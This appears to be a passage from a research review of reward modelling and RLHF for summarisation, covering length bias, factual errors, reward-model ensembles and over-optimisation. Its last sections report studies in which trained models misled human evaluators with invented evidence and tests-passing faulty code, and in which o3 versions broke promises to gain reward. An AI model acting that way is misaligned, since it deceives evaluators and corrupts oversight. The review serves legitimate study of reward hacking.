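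The experiment gives much weaker evidence for the square root. In that case, a plain $\log M$ curve reached 0.990, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy's results slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ did. The difference between the two curves was statistically significant for both larger proxies with clean labels, but not in at least half of the ten combinations.

This isn't surprising, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. A straight line in $\log M$ drawn between 600 and 300,000 comparisons differs from the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve by at most about 4% of the total rise. There is therefore strong evidence that returns are roughly logarithmic, but only weak evidence about their exact form. The fits also allow any starting level $a$, so they don't test the predicted factor of 1.4. They describe how high the peak is, not how far a policy should move to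 reach it.

Each prompt in the training data came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curves therefore combine the benefits of more comparisons and more varied prompts. A summarisation team that labels one or two pairs per post could see a different rate of improvement. The experiment also used no human labels or actual policy training, so it does not show whether the law holds for a summariser trained on people's choices.

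The gold scores for the researchers' four example prompts ranged from mildly to clearly lopsided, although the theory assumes they are normally distributed. The logarithmic pattern still fit well, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on this assumption.

### Larger policies against the same reward model

Results on policy size seem to conflict. In the book project, reinforcement learning improved on imitation by more at 175 billion parameters than at 6 billion. But when Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, the larger policy improved less from its starting point, though its gold scores were higher overall. The result was similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

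Gao and colleagues held the reward model fixed and varied only the policy. Wu and colleagues followed the 2020 method, in which the reward model was as large as the policy, and over many rounds they collected comparisons of their best policy's summaries and trained new reward models. Their result combines the effects of a larger policy, probably a larger reward model, and labels suited to the policy's current mistakes, so it doesn't show that a larger policy gains more from the same reward model.

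A fixed reward model probably helps a larger policy less because the policy's outputs vary less in quality. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the maximum gain is proportional to $\sigma$, the spread in quality. If a small policy often misses the point of a post and a large one rarely does, choosing among the large one's summaries can't raise quality as much. The remaining differences are also subtler, so a small reward model is more likely to get them wrong.

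Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, but Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the same pattern with much larger models. With the reward model fixed at 32 billion parameters, the average gain on mathematics, coding and science questions fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to about 200 billion parameters. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters. Larger models answer more of these questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so part of the decline may occur because they start closer to the maximum score, a limit that summaries don't have.

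### Larger reward models for the same policy

Hou and colleagues got a modest improvement from replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion one. A 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests before reinforcement learning, 52.3 after training with the smaller reward model and 53.5 after training with the larger one. These runs sampled four responses per prompt; with 16, the difference between the reward models narrowed from 1.2 points to 0.6.

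The smaller reward model did clearly better on AlignBench, a test of general response quality that is closer to summarisation. Hou and colleagues suggest the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preferences.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found larger benefits in open-ended writing. The study trained policies to write short stories, using language models as judges in place of ordinary reward models. The judges ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies from 0.6 to 8 billion. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit users' votes for stories, served as the gold standard.

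A 4-billion-parameter policy did best with a 14-billion-parameter judge, peaking at an Elo rating of 1,719, compared with 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter one. In a curve fitted to all the results, the rating rises by about 136 points each time the judge doubles in size, which is enough to win about 69% of comparisons. Doubling the policy's size adds about 176 points. That doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because these ratings measure the quality of the final stories, not how much training improved them.

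These figures are for judges that name the better story immediately. Among judges trained to reason in writing first, size helped less consistently, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

The benefit of judges larger than the policy also seems to conflict with Swamy and colleagues' result on TL;DR, where reward models much larger than the policy were no better at picking summaries. But their reward models chose among similar samples from a fixed policy, whereas Raychev and colleagues trained on each judge's choices for hundreds of steps, so the judge had to assess stories increasingly unlike those it was trained on. A larger judge may be more useful in that setting, even if a small one is good enough for ordinary samples.

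### Accuracy as a guide to training value

Raychev and colleagues also found that more accurate judges often trained worse policies. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but those that answered immediately produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier checkpoint of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later checkpoint from the same run, with 82.3%.

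The gold model also answered immediately, which may have favoured judges of the same kind. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the ones from immediate-answer judges only 52.5% of the time, which is too close to even to show which kind of judge is better. The warning about accuracy is better supported, since Lee and colleagues also found that a less accurate reward model could produce the better summariser. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons counts all mistakes equally, but some mistakes push the policy much further in the wrong direction than others.

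More data doesn't improve accuracy for every kind of judgement. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as preferences. As data and model size grew, the models got steadily better at spotting answers that contained deliberate errors or missed the question. On questions of knowledge, mainly the larger models improved. On tests of people's or AI judges' subjective preferences, there was no clear trend.

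The researchers think this is partly because the larger models became more neutral about style, while the people and models providing judgements for the subjective tests still favoured certain styles, such as longer answers. Labellers comparing summaries make both objective and subjective judgements. They have to notice invented details, and these judgements probably get easier to predict with scale. They also have to decide whether they prefer more coverage or a shorter text, and those judgements may not get easier to predict.

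### Which comparisons to add

Labelling new posts probably helps more than labelling more summaries of the same posts. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with as many as 40 solutions each. For the same total amount of data, using more questions with fewer solutions each consistently worked better. But labelling new posts also takes labellers more time per comparison, since in the book project they worked fastest when they read a passage once and compared three summaries of it.

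Adding prompts to the reinforcement learning stage, which uses no human labels, seems to help much less. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and found that most of the improvement came early in training, although the reward kept rising. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the results worse, apparently because good prompts were scarce.

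A reward model also needs fewer comparisons if it is given the criteria for judging them. The judge in *CDRRM* (2026), which receives a written rubric with each pair of responses, improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples but showed no further benefit from as many as 20,000. Training first on forum votes can reduce the need for human labels too. When Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their StackExchange-trained models on 7,000 to 800,000 human comparisons, the earlier training helped most with the smaller datasets, in some tests by more than 10%.

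## Which flaws in the reward model show up in the summaries, and what reduces them?

OpenAI's 2020 reward models usually gave a lower score to a summary that got the facts backwards, but they scored long summaries too highly. Stiennon and colleagues found this by testing the models on pairs in which one summary was meant to be better. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model preferred that summary:

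| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| Summary that a labeller had improved | Same summary before the edit | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Three sentences from the post, in order | Same sentences, shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Reference | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
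| Post's title | Title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

For the second row, labellers made small edits to summaries, and other people compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. They preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, so the larger reward model did almost as well as a person. One edit to a summary about a crush changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her" and raised the score by 0.64. With that gap, the reward model predicts that 65% of labellers would prefer the corrected version, a modest margin given that the mistake reversed the poster's feelings. In another case, a friend had smashed the poster's phone. The labeller changed the summary to say that the poster had lost a phone rather than a friend, and the score fell by 0.64.

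When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76.4% of the time. When the edit lengthened the summary, both figures were about 89%. The repeated title is a clearer sign of a bias towards length, because the second copy adds words but no information, yet the larger model still scored the doubled title higher in about 42% of cases.

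The last row uses posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose posters aren't asking for advice. The smaller reward model still scored the summary with the pointless question higher about two thirds of the time. Many other posts in TL;DR do ask for advice, so it had probably learned to reward the question everywhere. The heavily over-optimised policy described earlier ended its summaries with a plea for help, which may be an extreme form of the same preference. The larger reward model mostly got this test right but did worse than the smaller one on the repeated title, so a bigger model doesn't remove every flaw.

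### Length

Labellers also favour longer summaries, but slightly less than the reward model does. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, labellers preferred the longer one 57% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher 60% of the time.

Optimisation can greatly amplify a slight preference. If the reward model scores the longer of two equally likely summaries 0.1 higher, it is predicting that 52.5% of labellers would choose the longer one. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best possible policy would then write the longer summary about seven times as often as the shorter one ($e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.4$).

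Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from PPO comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks, then grouped the answers by length in steps of 20 tokens. They compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group, where any improvement can't come from a shift to longer answers.

| Task | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate of PPO | Win rate with length as the only reward |
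|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to general questions | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Answers to technical questions | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the imitation model. For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the answer's length in tokens, $1 - |\ell/L - 1|$, where $\ell$ is that length and $L$ is a target length. This worked about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. However, the judges were language models, which may themselves favour longer answers.

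Longer answers were only part of the explanation. On general questions, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary PPO policy. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the imitation model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Removing the KL penalty lowered the win rate from 56% to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with real description.

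None of these tasks is summarisation, and OpenAI's summaries were limited to 48 tokens. Length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation on TL;DR, compared with 98% of the reward gain on general questions.

Changing the reinforcement learning stage has helped only partly. Singhal and colleagues tried strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards, penalising length directly and leaving out very long answers. Answers were usually shorter than ordinary PPO's but stayed longer than the imitation model's, and the judges never preferred them to ordinary PPO's. Training with the direct length penalty failed on two of the three tasks.

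The researchers balanced the reward model's training comparisons for general questions so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Adding artificial training pairs worked better: the correlation roughly halved, to 0.35, and accuracy was 62.5%.

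OpenAI's book project largely avoided length bias before any training by having labellers judge how good each summary was for its length. Wu and colleagues told labellers comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one to imagine that the writers had been given budgets of exactly 100 and 200 tokens, and to choose the summary that used its budget better. This is probably the easiest remedy for a team that is still collecting comparisons, though it can't repair an existing dataset. It also assumes that readers want the best summary at each length, when some would read a few more words to learn more.

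More recent methods adjust the reward during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of a chatbot's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaled rewards, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the score on a test of chat quality still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Another method, ODIN, which is one of several baselines in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), aims to separate length from quality by giving the reward model two outputs.

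*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards a summariser for covering the right topics and adds a penalty on length. The topic reward could encourage the summariser to repeat topic words, but two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries and found no such repetition. If they missed nothing, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. They credit the length penalty with some of this, but reading one system's summaries doesn't show what would have happened without the penalty.

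### Fluent mistakes

Readers notice clumsy sentences at once but usually have to check the source to find false ones. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how this affects people's ratings. One group of crowd workers marked errors in 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusals to do the task lowered a text's rating most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the source had much less effect.

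The researchers then had models write in a confident or a hesitant tone, and carefully checked some of the texts themselves. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for confident texts. Confident texts also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though this doesn't show which caused which. A reward model trained on judgements like these could learn to reward a confident tone more than accuracy.

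Asking people to rate accuracy separately helps only to a degree. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a text false. A bad overall impression seems to influence how people judge details.

OpenAI trained its labellers much more thoroughly than most crowd workers are trained, so they probably missed fewer errors. But they still had to weigh accuracy against coverage, and four out of seven chose the inaccurate summary of the wedding-dress post. Stiennon and colleagues found that, across models, coverage ratings correlated strongly with ratings of overall quality.

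Factual mistakes also remained common in the book summaries. The most frequent complaint was that the models confused characters and attributed one person's actions to another. Sometimes they gave the protagonist the author's name. The 2020 reward models detected this kind of error well in Reddit summaries, but books have more characters, and mistakes accumulate as the model summarises its own summaries. Wu and colleagues had labellers highlight inaccurate passages, then trained on those highlights before training the reward model. This didn't help, though they describe the attempt as very exploratory.

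### Rewarding only what the source supports

Another remedy is to reward accuracy directly. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text should also accept the statement. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an existing 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier as the reward, with no human comparisons of summaries. For a source $x$ and summary $y$, the full reward is

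$$(1-\alpha)\log P(x \text{ entails } y) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ keeps the policy closer to the imitation model.

Their main test used XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose opening sentence serves as the reference summary. That sentence often contains details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates it learns to add details of its own. Human raters checked 100 summaries of each kind:

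| Source of the summary | Fully supported by the article | Covers what matters | Concise | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 24% | 63% | 30% | |
| Imitation | 27% | 62% | 35% | 21.7 |
| Imitation of supported references only | 31% | 61% | 34% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 39% | 71% | 45% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 57% | 78% | 61% | 17.7 |

The third row compares imitation and reinforcement learning using the same classifier. Removing the 40% of demonstrations that the classifier rejected helped imitation very little, while using the classifier as a reward for reinforcement learning doubled the share of supported summaries.

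Some of the improvement came from omitting details or making them vaguer. The researchers examined 60 summaries whose classification changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. For example, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. Human raters still thought the shorter summaries covered the important points better, so most of the lost details were probably unimportant on this dataset. A policy with only 220 million parameters cut much more, shrinking its summaries to half the length of the references.

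The policy also can't learn to avoid mistakes that the classifier accepts. With the weaker penalty, the classifier judged 95% of summaries to be supported, while human raters, who had strict instructions, judged only 57% to be supported. Most of the remaining errors were small additions such as names, numbers and job titles. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. He had in fact been an ambassador, so the classifier may have relied on background knowledge.

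On TL;DR, imitation was already fairly accurate. The same classifier judged 94.1% of the imitation model's summaries to be supported, compared with 94.6% for OpenAI's human-feedback policy and 99.4% for the policy trained on entailment. OpenAI's summaries were about a third longer than the imitation model's, so human feedback seems to have added content without adding errors. But the comparison favours the entailment policy, because it was trained on the classifier used to score it. On a different measure, based on answering questions, that policy led the other two by only about three points.

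Combining several imperfect checks may reduce the dependence on one classifier. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) generate pairs of similarly worded summaries and score both with several weak measures of accuracy. They turn the scores into preferences and discard pairs on which the measures strongly disagree. Because the two summaries share most of their wording, the preference is more likely to reflect a factual difference than a difference in style. The method improved factual consistency and needs only source documents, not human labels. The preferences can still favour summaries with errors that none of the measures detect.

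Accuracy can also be one part of a broader reward. *MaxIM* (2026) trains a model to keep a running summary during a long task. Its reward gives more weight to including enough information than to being consistent with what has happened, so the model can't do well by writing very little. *MaxIM* also subtracts a constant from the reward so that a summary of ordinary quality earns nothing. Otherwise the model could collect more reward by making the task last longer.

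### Repeated phrases

At one point, the book project's policies began too many summaries with "[X] reflects", where X is a character's name. Wu and colleagues had been starting each round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy, and measuring the KL penalty from that policy too.

The formula for the best possible policy suggests why this narrows a model's style. After one round, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If the next round starts from that policy and uses a similar reward model, its optimum is proportional to

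$$\big(\pi_{\text{start}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big)\,e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{start}}\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

After $k$ rounds the exponent is $kr/\beta$, the same as in a single round with the penalty coefficient $\beta$ divided by $k$. Most of the project's runs used $\beta = 0.02$, so five such rounds would be like one round at $\beta = 0.004$. Even a phrase that raises the score only slightly becomes more common with each round.

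The researchers therefore went back to starting every round from the latest imitation model and measuring the penalty against that model. Only the accumulated comparisons carry over, so the policy has to relearn what it learned in earlier rounds. This prevents the narrowing from building up across rounds, but some still happens within each round. Kirk and colleagues also found that a single round of feedback training made summaries of the same post much more alike.

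### Several reward models instead of one

Averaging the scores of several reward models should cancel out mistakes that only one of them makes. Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The error of an average of $m$ models then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

If $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance to $0.6\sigma^2$, but even a thousand can't bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share.

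OpenAI's two sizes of reward model probably shared many errors. On pairs of summaries from the larger imitation model, they agreed with each other 79% of the time. One agreed with labellers on 67.5% of pairs and the other on 69.7%, so if their errors were independent, they would have agreed with each other about 67% of the time, after allowing for labellers' own mistakes.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested averaging reward models on TL;DR. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human comparisons. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, for example, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked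 the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore don't show how differently two reward models will behave when a policy optimises against them.

In the best-of-64 test, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those from the imitation model 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the models had the same pretraining and 90% when their pretraining differed. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may have inflated all three figures. But PaLM 2, which had not seen those comparisons, also favoured the averaged models.

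Averaging helped in reinforcement learning too. The researchers trained separate policies with KL penalties of different strengths. Among the policies that moved further from the imitation model, the judge's scores sometimes fell even as the reward being optimised rose. This happened most often with a single reward model and least often with five separately pretrained ones. PaLM 2's scores showed more of a decline than those of the judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward model, so such a judge can miss flaws it shares with the reward model.

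Averaging reward models barely reduced some flaws. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length during training, as did the amount of text they shared with the post. In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer and copied only slightly more. When Eisenstein and colleagues used entailment rewards on XSum, every policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A chatbot learned to write about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data.

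Differences between reward models' scores may be useful for summaries similar to the training data, but the models may all make the same error on text far outside it. Since the policy moves towards whatever scores highly, it can end up producing text that all the models overrate.

Pretraining five models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, such as one network with several final layers. Another option is to average the parameters of several reward models into a single one, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. But these models all start from the same network, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining are less varied and help less.

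*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a case where averaging parameters didn't help. It tests WARM, the best-known version of that method, and two other reward models designed to resist exploitation. During PPO, biased responses became more common with all three, and the increase was much faster with WARM. All three had learned to score biased responses above unbiased ones. If that preference is already in the training data, combining models trained on that data won't remove it.

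### When the evaluator is wrong

Feedback training can also produce mistakes that people find harder to detect, and the remedies so far rely on careful human judgement as the standard. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with models of about 7 billion parameters on reading questions and programming, where they could establish the right answer independently. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for being right.

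Evaluators accepted the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after feedback training, but the answers were hardly more correct. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, this share rose by 18 points. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

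These results come from other tasks and depend heavily on the time limit. Labellers in the book project took about 2.5 minutes to read 600 tokens. At that speed, a 5,000-token passage would take about 20 minutes, so Wen's evaluators could check only parts of it. Someone comparing summaries of a short Reddit post can read the whole post and is much harder to mislead. The risk is greater with long reports or books, where a labeller might also have to rely on spot checks.

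Breaking a long text into short passages, as the book project did, lets labellers read everything they are judging. Automatic detection looks less promising so far. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting deliberately planted flaws, but it did no better than chance on these unplanned errors.

A more capable model might also act on its beliefs about what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents, some stating that the grader rewarded completing the task and others that it rewarded honesty. They then gave the models a coding task that could be completed only by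 breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the completion documents and 9% after training on the honesty documents, compared with 40% and 24% for an earlier version. The experiments didn't test summaries, and reward-seeking isn't needed to explain the 2020 summarisers' flaws, since PPO favours whatever scores well even if the policy has no beliefs about the reward model. The finding is more relevant to general-purpose models that have had similar training and now also write summaries. If such a model believed that graders preferred long or confident summaries, it might write them even for a user who had asked for something else, but these experiments don't show whether it would.
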